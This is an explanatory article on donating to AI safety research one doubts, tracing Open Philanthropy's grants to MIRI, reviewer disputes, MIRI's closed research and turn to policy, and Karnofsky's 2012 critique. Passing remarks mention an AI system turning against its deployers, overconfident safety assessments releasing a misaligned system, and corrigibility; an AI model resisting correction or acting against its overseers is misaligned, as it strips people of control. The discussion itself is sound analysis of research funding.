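# Donating to AI safety research you doubt: the arguments, the MIRI case and how funders decide

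## The donor's problem and the terms it uses

AI safety research aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing severe harm. Much of it concerns alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to behave as people intend. AI companies and universities do some of this work, and so do independent nonprofits, which depend on donations. A group normally works from a research agenda, which lists a set of problems and explains why the group thinks solving them would make advanced AI safer.

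A donor can take the risk from AI seriously and still find a particular group's research agenda unconvincing. Whether to give anyway is an old question in this field. Starting in 2016, large and small donors gave to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, while saying openly that its research had not convinced them. The arguments about such gifts come mostly from effective altruism and use its terms.

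### What effective altruism asks of a donor

Effective altruism is a research field and a social movement. The Centre for Effective Altruism's introduction, *Effective altruism in depth*, describes its aim as finding the best ways to do good and acting on the findings. Donors are asked to compare charities, because money that goes to one group cannot go to another, and because some charities help 100 or even 1,000 times as many people as others with the same resources. They are not required to give a set amount. Effective altruists look for problems that are large, tractable (extra effort would make a difference) and neglected. They include alignment partly because so few people study it. By the introduction's count, a few thousand researchers do, while hundreds of thousands or perhaps millions of people work to make AI more powerful.

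By this standard, a serious cause and honest staff are not enough to justify a donation, since another group may do more with the same money. But the donor doesn't have to expect the research to succeed, because a one-in-ten chance of something very valuable can be worth more than a near-certainty of something modest. Whether a doubtful donor should give therefore depends on how large the doubt is and what else the money could do.

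### What a research group sells

Donations to AI safety research mostly pay for researchers' time. Forethought, a group that studies large strategic questions about advanced AI, told donors in *Forethought has room for more funding* that it might soon want to hire more people than it could afford. The Center on Long-Term Risk, in its *Center on Long-Term Risk Annual Review and Fundraiser 2025*, asked for $400,000 to expand and to keep 12 months of reserves. In the appeal for its first fundraiser in six years, MIRI (2025) projected spending about $8M in 2026, roughly two-thirds of it on people. Technical research was MIRI's main focus until about 2022, but it now works mainly on public communication and policy.

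Donors pay for researchers' time, and what that time will produce is uncertain by design. In the discussion under *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a MIRI employee distinguished donors who want to buy "a specific known product" from donors content to fund varied experiments, many of which will fail. The employee wrote that the first group should give MIRI less. The employee still thought that one experiment, a research push in 2020 and 2021, had been the right bet, although it had produced essentially nothing. Another participant asked how MIRI could tell which projects had met their goals, and whether the goals had been worth meeting. The employee named two clear successes: the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and MIRI's research on agent foundations, which is mathematical work on how an ideal reasoner should form beliefs and make decisions. These are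 an insider's judgements, and an outside donor has little evidence for checking them or for telling a good bet that failed from a bad one.

### Why the product is hard to check

A charity that hands out malaria nets can count them, and researchers can compare death rates with and without the nets. *Effective altruism in depth* can therefore put the cost of saving a child's life at about $5,500, but there is no such figure for alignment research.

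Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*. Researchers ultimately need to know whether a highly capable system will turn against the people who deployed it, but nobody can safely run that trial. They rely instead on stand-ins such as honesty tests, experiments on weaker models and probes of a model's internal workings. Somebody must then judge how much the stand-in reveals about the system that matters. Bowkis and colleagues call this judgement a "hard-to-supervise fuzzy task", meaning one that lacks clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Their historical example is the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light waves. Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 forced physicists to give it up. That mistake did little harm, but in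 alignment the refutation might arrive only after a developer has released a dangerous system.

The paper is mainly about the plan to hand alignment research over to AI agents, but one of its footnotes applies to donors. The footnote lists allocating resources between research directions as one of the important hard-to-supervise tasks, and a donor who chooses between two research groups is doing this on a small scale.

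Some work is easier to judge. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, separates research that people can evaluate through experiments or formal methods from what he calls conceptual research, which is harder to evaluate. Even experimental results have limits. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) covers ten alignment failures that benchmarks or automated audits can measure, but according to the paper, these measurements are only proxies for how a model behaves in deployment, and the results may not carry over to open-ended research. In mathematical work on agent foundations, a competent reader can check a theorem's proof, but the theorem's relevance to making AI safe is a conceptual question, and usually the one the donor has doubts about.

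### Four kinds of doubt

"I am not convinced by this agenda" can mean at least four things, and a good reply to one may not address the others.

The donor may think that the agenda addresses the wrong problem. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues something similar about alignment research in general. He says that researchers usually treat alignment as a property of a single AI system, while much of the harm is likely to come from many systems interacting with people and institutions, so even well-aligned systems could together produce a bad outcome. A donor who accepts this won't be persuaded by hearing that the group's staff are brilliant or close to a result, because more money would buy more work on the wrong problem. Such a donor should test the agenda's premises and, if they fail, look for a group that works on something else.

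Another donor accepts that the problem is the right one but thinks it is intractable. Großmann separately argues this too. He cites proofs that deciding whether a system has a given alignment property on every possible input is NP-hard for simple neural networks (no known method solves every case in a reasonable time) and undecidable for fully general programs (no method can solve every case at all). He also concedes that these are worst-case results, which leave room for guarantees about narrow tasks. The donor can therefore ask whether a partial solution is worth having and what progress should be visible in a year or two. Working on a problem gives evidence of how hard it is, though it seldom shows whether it was the right problem. A modest first grant with a review date suits this doubt well.

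The agenda may instead be sound but the group's work on it poor. The donor can judge this by asking outside specialists to read what the group has already produced. The natural response is to fund a better group on the same agenda. If there isn't one, the donor has to ask whether money would improve the work, say by paying for stronger researchers, or only produce more of it at the same standard.

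Funding useless research loses the good the money could have done elsewhere. Funding harmful research also does damage, so a gift can be worse than no gift, and a large gift worse than a small one. Safety research may do harm by helping developers build more powerful AI sooner; the MIRI employee gave this fear as the reason MIRI years ago made its research closed by default. It may also give false reassurance. Bowkis and colleagues warn that an overconfident safety assessment could lead to the release of a misaligned system. A donor who worries about harm should hold back until the group shows how it would contain the damage. Secrecy is one way to contain it, but specialists cannot judge the quality of papers they are not allowed to read.

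### Beliefs, margins and the bar

Two pairs of ideas keep the rest of the argument straight. One concerns what the donor believes, the other what a gift changes.

A donor's own view is based on the arguments alone. It can include reasons that other people offer, but it gives no weight to the mere fact that they disagree. The donor's all-things-considered view adds that weight. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Independent impression* traces the distinction through several authors, including Gregory Lewis, who wrote of "credence by my lights" and "credence all things considered". (A credence is a degree of belief stated as a probability.) A donor can, without contradiction, have a low opinion of a research agenda on the first view and a higher one on the second. But mixing the two in conversation misleads listeners. If ten people each report a belief that they have already shifted towards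 those of the other nine, a listener will count ten independent judgements when there may be only two or three.

Marginal value is the good that the next donation does, which often differs from the average good done by all the money so far. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, argued that Smile Train, a charity that pays for surgery, was short of skilled surgeons rather than funds for its core programme. Even if its past operations were excellent, another donation might lead to few more. GiveWell uses the term "room for more funding" for the question of what an additional donation would result in. The term can also mean how much more money a group could use well. Donors can't easily avoid the question by earmarking a gift for a project they favour, because the charity can often move its unrestricted money out of that project and end up doing what it would have done anyway.

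Room for more funding can also change quickly. In December 2025 MIRI expected to end the year with $10M in reserve and wanted $16M, enough for two years' spending, so it sought $6M. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that it raised about $3.4M, including a matching grant, or 56% of the target. It adds that further large donations had helped MIRI roughly triple its reserves. If that is a multiple of the expected $10M, the December gap had closed by June, and a gift in June would have had a rather different effect from the same gift in December.

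The bar is the value of the best other use of the same money, which a gift must beat. It can be surprisingly hard to estimate. Karnofsky (2016), in *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, described how the grantmaker he co-founded, then called Open Philanthropy, tried to set its bar. In 2015 it compared grants with cash transfers to very poor people. A year later it was considering the "last dollar", the good that money would do if the funder saved it and spent it last. Karnofsky imagined four independent developments, each with a 10% chance of making the last dollar five times as good as GiveWell's top charities. The chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. Since 0.34 × 5 = 1.7, saving the money would beat giving to those charities even if saved money were worthless in every other case. He called the conclusion tentative and unstable, and thought it had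 very limited use for deciding on particular grants. A small donor's bar may be simpler, perhaps the best other group he or she knows of, but it is just as much a guess.

### Agenda A and agenda B

An example with invented numbers shows where the disagreements lie. A donor has $1M and two groups to choose from, each with its own agenda. The next $1M given to a group does 100 units of good if its agenda's premises are right and none if they are wrong. The donor's credence in each agenda is their own estimate of the probability that its premises are right.

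| | Agenda A | Agenda B |
|---|---|---|
| Credence that the premises are right | 15% | 10% |
| Value of the next $1M if they are right | 100 units | 100 units |
| Value of the next $1M if they are wrong | 0 units | 0 units |
| Expected value of the next $1M | 15 units | 10 units |

Agenda A is the best alternative to B, so the bar for B is 15 units. B offers 10, so on these numbers the donor should not fund it.

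The four doubts affect different numbers in the table. The 10% already reflects doubt about whether B addresses the right problem. A donor who also thought the problem was intractable or the work was poor would lower the 100 units. A donor who feared harm would replace the zero with a negative number. If B did 5 units of damage whenever its premises were wrong, its expected value would fall from 10 units to 5.5 (0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 5).

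The example shows that an argument for funding B has to change one of the numbers or add a term that the table leaves out, even though nobody has measured a unit of AI safety and few donors could tell a 10% credence from a 15% one. With everything else fixed, the gift to B beats the bar only if the credence rises above 15%, the value if right rises above 150 units, the bar drops below 10, or the gift has some further benefit worth more than 5. An argument that does none of this may be a reason to think well of the group, but it isn't a reason to fund it.

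Donors and their advisers have taken five main positions. The first is to accept the calculation as it stands and fund only research whose premises the donor believes. The second is to give to B because what the donor learns from the grant could improve much larger decisions later. The third is to look at the field as a whole and keep several approaches alive, on the grounds that nobody yet knows which will work and that money does more where funding is scarce. The fourth is to give weight to the judgement of B's researchers, who know the work best, and raise the 10% accordingly. The fifth, for donors who don't trust themselves to make any of these calculations, is to delegate the choice to somebody with more time and better information.

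## How doubtful funders came to support MIRI, and what followed

MIRI's largest funder published its doubts along with its grants, so outsiders can follow this case more closely than most. The institute began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its founders at first wanted to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence brings better morals. One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, came to think this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to making such systems safe. In 2013 it took its present name and made technical research its main work.

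That research was agent foundations, whose core MIRI also called highly reliable agent design. It studies what good reasoning would look like for a machine that is part of the world it reasons about. One problem, logical uncertainty, is how such a machine should assign probabilities to mathematical claims it has had no time to prove. Others are how it should decide when other agents can predict its choices or when copies of it face the same choice, and how it can trust a more capable successor without simulating everything the successor will do. Nobody at MIRI expected the theorems to serve as instructions for building a safe system. Nate Soares (2018), who then led the institute, described the aim in *2018 Update* as "deconfusion", which means reaching the point where people can think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense. MIRI compared the field to people trying to reach the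 Moon before the discovery of calculus or Newtonian mechanics.

### The 2016 review

Open Philanthropy's staff had talked with MIRI for years, and Karnofsky had published a critique of it in 2012. When Open Philanthropy considered a grant in 2016, it found MIRI's research especially hard to evaluate. MIRI worked outside mainstream academia, its research often didn't fit into any academic subfield, and few people clearly had the background to judge it. Open Philanthropy therefore arranged a review of five results from the previous 18 months that MIRI considered its most noteworthy.

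The five results were chosen to favour work by newer staff, at Open Philanthropy's request. Open Philanthropy wanted to know what the next researcher hired with its money would add, and to avoid older work that might have involved Paul Christiano, who was by then one of its advisors. Four of the results concerned logical uncertainty. The other, a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, concerned how a system can reason reliably about computations like its own. MIRI had not yet written up one of the five, a result called logical induction, and presented it in person.

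Four technical advisors (Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) divided up the four written papers, with two advisors reviewing each. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and one graduate student, whom it did not name publicly. None of these eight reviewed logical induction, because MIRI had asked for confidentiality. Christiano reviewed it with Daniel Dewey, the Open Philanthropy officer responsible for AI risk. Separately, Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda and how it related to making AI safer. The staff and advisors then met for a day to compare impressions.

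The advisors generally did not believe that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for reducing the risk. Some thought that solutions could help but would be hard to reach. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if AI powerful enough to transform society arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the training of large neural networks. Reviewers found the work so far technically nontrivial but unimpressive, with the notable exception of Fallenstein and Kumar's paper. Those who read the draft paper disagreed about it. According to Open Philanthropy, the advisors saw the total output as what one might expect from an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student over one to three years.

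Before the review, MIRI predicted that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without much more back-and-forth than they had time for, and that this would probably be true whether or not it had made substantial progress. If MIRI was right, the poor reviews were weak evidence about the quality of its research, since good and bad work would have received much the same response. But a group doing worthless work could make the same prediction and also be right. Open Philanthropy knew of no compelling alternative to such reviews, beyond the long conversations it was already having with MIRI and other researchers.

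In its response, MIRI (2016) described the reviews as "generally negative" and mostly in line with its low-confidence predictions. It thought the criticisms were reasonable on the whole. Its main objection was that two of the papers the reviewers considered unimportant had led directly to logical induction, a more significant result. MIRI suggested that the reviewers had missed the papers' importance either because it had explained them badly or because their importance was inherently hard to judge from the papers alone.

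### The first grant

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress and, tentatively, that its agenda had little potential compared with other research Open Philanthropy might fund. It gave MIRI $500,000 for one year, about a quarter of MIRI's budget. It decided against giving $1.5M a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers.

One of several reasons for supporting MIRI was doubt about the assessment itself. Of the four advisors, Christiano had thought about these topics the longest, and he tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI. If the research was better than it looked, support could be very valuable, because traditional funders were less likely to pay for it than for most other work in the field. The research might also improve, because MIRI had been doing it full-time only since 2013 and had announced a second agenda,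 focused on machine learning, in May 2016.

Open Philanthropy's other reasons had little to do with MIRI's research agenda. It expected a grant to increase the number of technical people thinking carefully about AI risk, mostly without drawing them away from more useful work. It valued MIRI's unusual pessimism because it thought someone in the field should focus on how standard approaches could go wrong. MIRI had also written about the alignment problem in depth as early as 2001, and Open Philanthropy's advisors and decision-makers agreed that this deserved some support. Finally, Open Philanthropy thought MIRI's staff had earned a "participation grant" for the time they spent on the review, though this would not have justified the full sum.

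The calculation in the previous section counts only the good the next sum will do, so paying for past service makes little sense under it. Open Philanthropy partly answered this objection by treating the past as evidence that MIRI, having done good in ways that were hard to foresee, might do so again. A donor could accept that argument and still think agent foundations worthless.

Open Philanthropy thought it could justify any grant between $0 and $1.5M a year. It chose the amount that would most accurately signal its view that MIRI had substantial value but did not merit full funding. It worried that MIRI had little hands-on experience of machine learning and limited contact with academia, and that its undiplomatic manner had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem. Open Philanthropy would probably renew the grant after a year. It expected to review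 its support in more depth after two years, when it would want a stronger and more easily evaluated case for the research, impressive results from the machine learning agenda, or other new benefits.

### Cotton-Barratt's donation and his dispute with a reviewer

In November 2016 Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher in the effective altruism community, explained why he was donating to MIRI for the first time. His opinion of its approach had hardly changed. Neither its research agenda nor anyone else's convinced him, and he wanted the field to pursue several. But safety research with ties to mainstream machine learning was now growing quickly and was short of talent more than money, whereas MIRI had a supply of recruits and had just missed a fundraising target. He guessed that this favoured MIRI by a factor of 5 to 20 for someone giving money rather than labour, though he called the number pretty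 uncertain. He also gave some weight to intuitions that MIRI's researchers couldn't yet explain, because they had once failed to show him why decision theory mattered for AI safety and had succeeded more than a year later. Luke Muehlhauser, a former MIRI executive who then worked at Open Philanthropy but had no part in its grant to MIRI, replied that he had donated that year for very similar reasons.

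Cotton-Barratt thought the graduate-student comparison was unfair. He would have been ecstatic if a bright student he had set to work on AI safety, unsupervised, had produced what MIRI did. He suspected that the reviewers had judged the difficulty of the theorems, while he cared about what he called theory-building, which meant framing a problem so that others can attack it. A good framing sometimes makes the remaining mathematics easy, and a reviewer looking for hard proofs would then miss the contribution.

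Steinhardt, who had been one of the reviewers, answered that he cared a lot about theory-building and that at least some of the others did too. He quoted reviews that criticised the papers' framing. One outside reviewer asked why a paper's central property was the right one to want. The reviewer also objected that the authors had lost sight of what motivated the problem, and that the paper never discussed how much computation was needed, although its subject was how a reasoner with limited resources should form beliefs. A reviewer of another paper considered two situations its mathematics might describe and found that it fitted neither well. Steinhardt added that nobody can judge a definition apart from the theory it makes possible.

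Cotton-Barratt had taken many of the objections for complaints about unclear writing, but he conceded that he hadn't quite done his homework and that the review had been significantly concerned with theory-building. The remaining disagreement, which was smaller and harder to settle, was whether MIRI was building useful theory and explaining it badly or not building anything useful. Cotton-Barratt gave MIRI the benefit of the doubt. Open Philanthropy, as he understood it, suspected that if MIRI could not express the value of the work clearly, there might not be much value in it. He found this somewhat persuasive, because he thought natural and correct ideas tend to be easier to explain.

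### Dewey's 10%

Open Philanthropy had said it would write more about the research, and in 2017 Dewey published an assessment of highly reliable agent design. He had trouble getting a crisp argument out of his many conversations with MIRI, so he reconstructed the case in a general form. In his version, advanced AI will have enormous effects, and past some point people may be unable to intervene. Developers who lack a satisfying account of how a system should reason will make many mistakes when they design it, and even minor mistakes are likely to be catastrophic. The safe course is therefore to understand reasoning thoroughly first.

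Dewey accepted much of this, including that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfying and that some design mistakes would be catastrophic. But he doubted whether MIRI's theory would fit the systems people would actually build. He had found no case in which a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped anyone fix a real AI system or design a better one. The work had also won fewer strong advocates among AI researchers than he would expect if it were very promising. He thought there was about a 20% chance that the work would significantly help researchers build aligned AI if it reached a high level of maturity and relatively little other alignment research took place.

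He then dropped the second supposition. Other researchers were exploring ways to use human demonstrations and feedback to train systems to reason in ways people approve of. Dewey was about 75% confident that this research was more promising. If it worked, agent foundations would have little left to contribute. Taking this work into account halved his credence to about 10%, which he considered the right figure for making decisions. A donor using that figure would have to discount it further for the chance that the research never matures.

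Dewey thought MIRI's staff were careful and well-informed, and without their optimism his credence in the research would have been below 10%. He was glad to support some of the work because few others would fund it and he thought a 10% chance was worthwhile. But he thought MIRI was already about the right size for finding out whether the research mattered more than it seemed to, and he was ambivalent about funding its growth.

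Soares called Dewey's reconstruction decent but shifted its emphasis. He worried about early decisions that look small but make a system very hard to align later. He compared them to a choice made in the early 1970s about how the C programming language stores text, which still causes security holes. He did not expect every small bug to end in disaster, because a flawed project would most likely fail to work or be so obviously misaligned that its developers would know not to release it. He also thought a good theory of logical uncertainty could help in a similar way to probability theory, which researchers draw on when they use Bayesian arguments to justify machine learning methods.

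Dewey asked for an example of a failure that a result in agent foundations would prevent. MIRI answered that particular research problems seldom match particular failures, and that better understanding should help with many failures at once. This is a reasonable view of basic science, but it leaves a donor with no intermediate result to look for.

### The renewals of 2017, 2019 and 2020

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $3.75M over three years ($1.25M a year) to cover about half of MIRI's budget. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) gives two main reasons. First, Open Philanthropy had by then made several more grants in AI safety, so a large one to MIRI no longer looked like an outsized endorsement of MIRI's approach. Second, it had received a very positive review of logical induction from a machine learning researcher who was interested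 in AI safety and regarded as outstanding in the field. It had previously found nobody similarly qualified who was as excited. On balance, its technical advisors' views still left it sceptical of the research, but it was now much more confident that the work had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable".

A single review can matter this much if MIRI was right that outsiders would seldom be impressed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a qualified reviewer praises the work 20% of the time if it is valuable and 5% of the time if it is not. A donor who starts out thinking the work has a 10% chance of being valuable should raise that to about 31% after one favourable review, because praise is four times as likely if the work is valuable. One unfavourable review should lower it only to about 9%. But if eight such reviewers give independent opinions and only one is favourable,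 the seven unfavourable ones nearly cancel it and the donor ends at about 12%. The decision therefore depended on giving this reviewer more weight than the earlier ones, either because of the reviewer's standing or because logical induction was a better result than the papers the earlier reviewers had read.

Outsiders could not check that judgement, because in 2017 Open Philanthropy published neither the reviewer's name nor what the reviewer wrote. In a comment under Cotton-Barratt's post, a reader named Dunja complained that Open Philanthropy had given only a few lines of explanation for a grant more than seven times the size of the first. She said that no peer-reviewed journal had published the logical induction paper. When she wrote to Open Philanthropy, it told her that it had relied largely on the reviewer's reasoning and had no permission to share the reasoning or the reviewer's name.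 She argued that a funder should invite competing proposals and put them before a panel of experts. In 2016 Open Philanthropy had also kept its reviewers anonymous, but it had published what the outside reviewers wrote about the finished papers, which is why Steinhardt could quote them to Cotton-Barratt.

Open Philanthropy made two more grants, in 2019 (described in its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, 2019) and 2020. Both times, it wrote that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before and that a committee had set the amount. All four grants were for MIRI's work in general.

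| Grant | Sum | How Open Philanthropy arrived at it |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 for one year | A signal of its attitude, within a range of $0 to $1.5M a year |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 over three years | About half of MIRI's budget |
| February 2019, with an addition in November | $2,652,500 over two years | Aggregated judgements of a committee |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 | Aggregated judgements of a committee |

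The four grants total about $14.6M. In 2016, Open Philanthropy expected to stop renewing its support after two or three years unless it saw a stronger case for the research. The 2017 review provided some of that case. Open Philanthropy made no further claims for the research when it explained the two later grants, so its support grew several times over while its stated opinion of the research stayed about the same.

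### Research that nobody outside could read

By then much of the money was paying for work that the 2016 reviewers had never seen. The *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* announced that MIRI would explore new research directions while continuing with agent foundations. The new work involved writing software to test ideas. One aim was to find an alternative to gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment developers use to train neural networks) that would be transparent from the start. Open Philanthropy had hoped in 2016 that MIRI might move closer to machine learning. But Soares wrote in 2018 that MIRI was not particularly focused on deep neural networks, and that people who weren't excited by logical induction probably wouldn't be excited by the new work either.

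He also announced that most of MIRI's research would stay private unless somebody decided to release it. One reason was that publishing might speed up AI development, and it was hard to tell in advance which insights would do so. Researchers who worried about this avoided whole areas of thought, and reported thinking more freely in closed meetings. Soares added that explaining half-formed ideas took time and did outsiders little good. A drawback he acknowledged was that prospective donors would find it harder to know whether the work was worth supporting. He expected MIRI to face this problem in full, but said it could now accept it, partly because money had become less of a constraint. The doubtful donors of 2016 and 2017 had helped to ease that constraint, and the new policy made their doubts harder to resolve.

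Soares was hopeful in 2018, writing that nobody involved expected the new research to die soon. At the end of 2019, with a research team of nearly 20 and a budget of about $6M, MIRI reported slower progress than it had expected, but Soares still felt that the work was moving steadily and expected exciting results reasonably soon. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), he wrote that the project had "largely failed", in the sense that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. He could not say whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the problem or a flaw in the theory. A flaw in the theory would matter most to an outside donor, because it would call for a different agenda rather than a better team.

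MIRI's spending peaked in 2020, at about $7.7M. It listed roughly $6.4M in support for the year, of which $4.38M came from Open Philanthropy. The research that failed was the work begun in 2017, and MIRI continued with agent foundations. It found two pieces of its public work that year most interesting. One was Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a new way to describe the boundary between an agent and its surroundings. The other was infra-Bayesianism, Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's theory of reasoning for cases where none of the reasoner's hypotheses is true.

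### From research to policy

MIRI spent the next two years looking for a better research plan. It came to believe that alignment research across the field, including its own, was going far too slowly to prevent a catastrophe. Then the public and policymakers reacted to ChatGPT and GPT-4 with more concern about AI than MIRI had expected. In 2023 MIRI changed its priorities to pursuing an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI and communicating in support of one. One staff member, Lisa Thiergart, recorded her dissent because she thought research was MIRI's greater advantage beyond the short term.

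The agent foundations team left in the middle of 2024. MIRI announced that Garrabrant and the others would continue as independent researchers. Abram Demski (2024), in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, wrote more bluntly that MIRI had eliminated the team as part of its change of strategy. He had been out of a job for a little over a month, had spent much of the first half of the year on the decision and then on applications, and had not yet found funding. In 2016 Open Philanthropy had argued that little money would reach this research from elsewhere, and Demski's search is a small piece of evidence that this was still true in 2024.

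Other groups had taken up some of MIRI's problems much earlier, though mostly not the ones Open Philanthropy reviewed. Dewey noted in 2017 that researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI were publishing on corrigibility (whether an AI system will let people correct it) and on how to specify human values, topics his advisors had always found more promising. The MIRI employee who counted the core agenda a clear success wrote, speaking personally, that many of the team's ideas had become foundational to how the wider AI field discusses agency. If the employee is right, the agenda did influence the field, but that falls short of the help in building an actual system that Dewey was asking for.

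Donations made for research also funded MIRI during the change. Vermeer (2024) explained in *MIRI's 2024 End-of-Year Update* that MIRI had not needed to run a fundraiser since 2019, because it had received large gifts in 2020 and 2021 and its research programme had shrunk. Some of the money given in 2020 for mathematics may therefore have helped pay for a book tour. MIRI was about to end 2024 with $16M in reserve, and did not know how many of the people who had paid for alignment research would pay for policy work.

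MIRI spent about $7.1M in 2025. Yudkowsky and Soares's book reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list but cost far more than it brought in. A separate team drafted an international agreement to stop the development of superintelligence, and MIRI's chief executive testified to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons. MIRI still supported a small amount of technical alignment research.

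About 350 people gave to MIRI's fundraiser in December 2025. Of these, 195 were new donors, who gave 38% of the total before matching. Early in 2026 an anonymous donor added $2.9M, and MIRI received $10M from Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose foundation, Good Ventures, had been Open Philanthropy's main funder. His gift was more than two-thirds of what Open Philanthropy had given in its four grants combined. By then MIRI had largely stopped doing the research Open Philanthropy doubted.

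### Which of the 2016 doubts have held up

The worry about evaluation has held up best. Open Philanthropy found MIRI's work hard to assess in 2016, even though it could send papers to reviewers. Two years later most of the new research was closed, and outsiders knew it had failed only because Soares told them.

Events have also made the scenario behind the advisors' doubts look more likely. They had thought agent foundations especially unlikely to help if transformative AI came through deep learning within 20 years, by 2036. In a poll of most MIRI researchers in autumn 2023, the median expectation for human-level general AI was nine years, which falls within that period. MIRI's leaders also thought it more plausible than before that dangerous systems could arrive with few or no further advances in algorithms. If these expectations are right, the world is in the situation where the advisors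 expected least from the research, though they may still have been wrong about what it could do there.

MIRI's change of course is weaker evidence than it looks. MIRI lost faith that anyone's technical research, including the machine learning work Open Philanthropy preferred, would avert catastrophe in time. It never conceded that its own agenda had been the worse choice. The failure announced in 2020 is only indirect evidence about the 2016 review, because the reviewers had assessed a different programme. Soares's remark that the two programmes would appeal to the same people gives some reason to connect them, and it is fair to count the failure against the judgement of the people who chose both.

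Some of the doubts look too strong in hindsight. The reviewers had found MIRI's recent papers unimpressive, but within about a year a highly regarded specialist was enthusiastic about the result those papers led to. Open Philanthropy had also feared that MIRI's communication style would put mainstream scientists off the subject. Communication has since become MIRI's main work, and Yoshua Bengio, a leading deep learning researcher, endorsed the book. MIRI has not put mainstream scientists off altogether, though it says journalists were polarised, and endorsements don't show how many other scientists the book repelled.

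Open Philanthropy's less technical reasons for the grant also held up fairly well. MIRI's staff in 2020 included Evan Hubinger, who surveyed 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI, most of them far from agent foundations, and mentored two newcomers to the field. Open Philanthropy had hoped the grant would bring this kind of increase in people and approaches. It may also have been right to expect that MIRI would do good in unforeseen ways, if the policy work turns out to be valuable. Donors who think halting AI development would be a mistake will consider that work harmful.

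Nothing that has happened so far can settle the central doubt. Dewey's estimates assumed that agent foundations had reached a high level of maturity, which it never did, so they haven't been tested. Even if the theory had matured and proved useless, someone who gave it a 10% chance of being useful would have expected that result nine times out of ten. Nobody can say what MIRI would have found with $1.5M a year from 2016 either, or whether its researchers would have done better work elsewhere.

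## The case for funding only research you believe in

In 2012, four years before Open Philanthropy first funded MIRI, Holden Karnofsky wrote a long post explaining why GiveWell, which he was then running, would not recommend giving it money. GiveWell's readers had repeatedly asked for an evaluation of the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called. The post is still a good statement of the view that donors should fund only research whose premises they believe.

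### Karnofsky's objections

The institute hoped to design "Friendly" AI, a vastly intelligent system whose goals would be good for people. Karnofsky doubted that anyone could do this safely. Even if the institute built such a system and had a formal argument for its safety that 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked, he put the chance of disaster from switching it on above 90%. He argued that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them and correct mistakes along the way.

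Karnofsky also thought the institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool. Google Maps, for example, scores the possible routes and displays the best one, but it doesn't drive the car. An agent would work out the best action and then carry it out. If advanced AI could run as a tool, researchers could use it to study safety, which would probably make earlier theories of Friendliness obsolete. He thought the institute was increasing the risk by encouraging a focus on agents.

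His remaining objection was that the institute's work mattered only if AI made a sudden jump to general intelligence. If specialised systems improved step by step instead, they might change the world so much that theories written beforehand no longer applied. He saw a more than 90% chance that the institute's idea of Friendly and unfriendly goals would prove meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant. On that estimate alone, a donor's credence in the agenda would be below 10%, close to the figure Daniel Dewey reached by different reasoning in 2017.

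Karnofsky also gave heavy weight to the staff's competence, because the institute was not repeating something that had worked before. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique*, a discussion page, reprints his reasons in full. He thought that claims of such importance, if well argued, should have won more impressive endorsements. The institute had few goals that anyone could measure it against, and its staff seemed to credit themselves with superior rationality on little evidence. It had also lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's budget of $541,080. Karnofsky would have been extremely wary of funding a group this weak even if he had fully accepted its mission and known of no other group pursuing it. He warned that donors tend to judge a new venture by the organisations they have heard of, which are mostly the ones that succeeded.

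### "But if there's even a chance"

Supporters often told Karnofsky that even a tiny probability of success justified a donation because the institute's goal was so important. He considered this a form of Pascal's Mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger demands your wallet and promises an enormous reward in return. If you decide by multiplying the reward by its probability, the stranger can get your wallet by naming a big enough reward. Yudkowsky, who coined the term, also rejected such arguments.

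Karnofsky's answer was to discount an estimate more heavily the less evidence there is behind it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a donor expects a typical charity to do 1 unit of good per dollar, with a standard deviation of 1. A careful study puts one charity at 3 units, with a standard error of 1. A speculative argument puts another at 1,000 units, with a standard error of 1,000. If all these quantities are normally distributed, Bayes' rule weights each figure by the inverse of its squared error. The donor should then expect 2 units from the first charity and about 1.001 from the second. The large discount on the speculative estimate depends heavily on the assumption that exceptional charities are extremely rare. If a few charities do 1,000 times as much good as the typical one, the discount should be much smaller.

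The argument doesn't apply to many doubtful donors. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, replied that its leaders did not think the probability of a large impact was tiny. A donor who gives an agenda a 10% chance isn't falling for Pascal's mugging either, provided he or she can defend that estimate.

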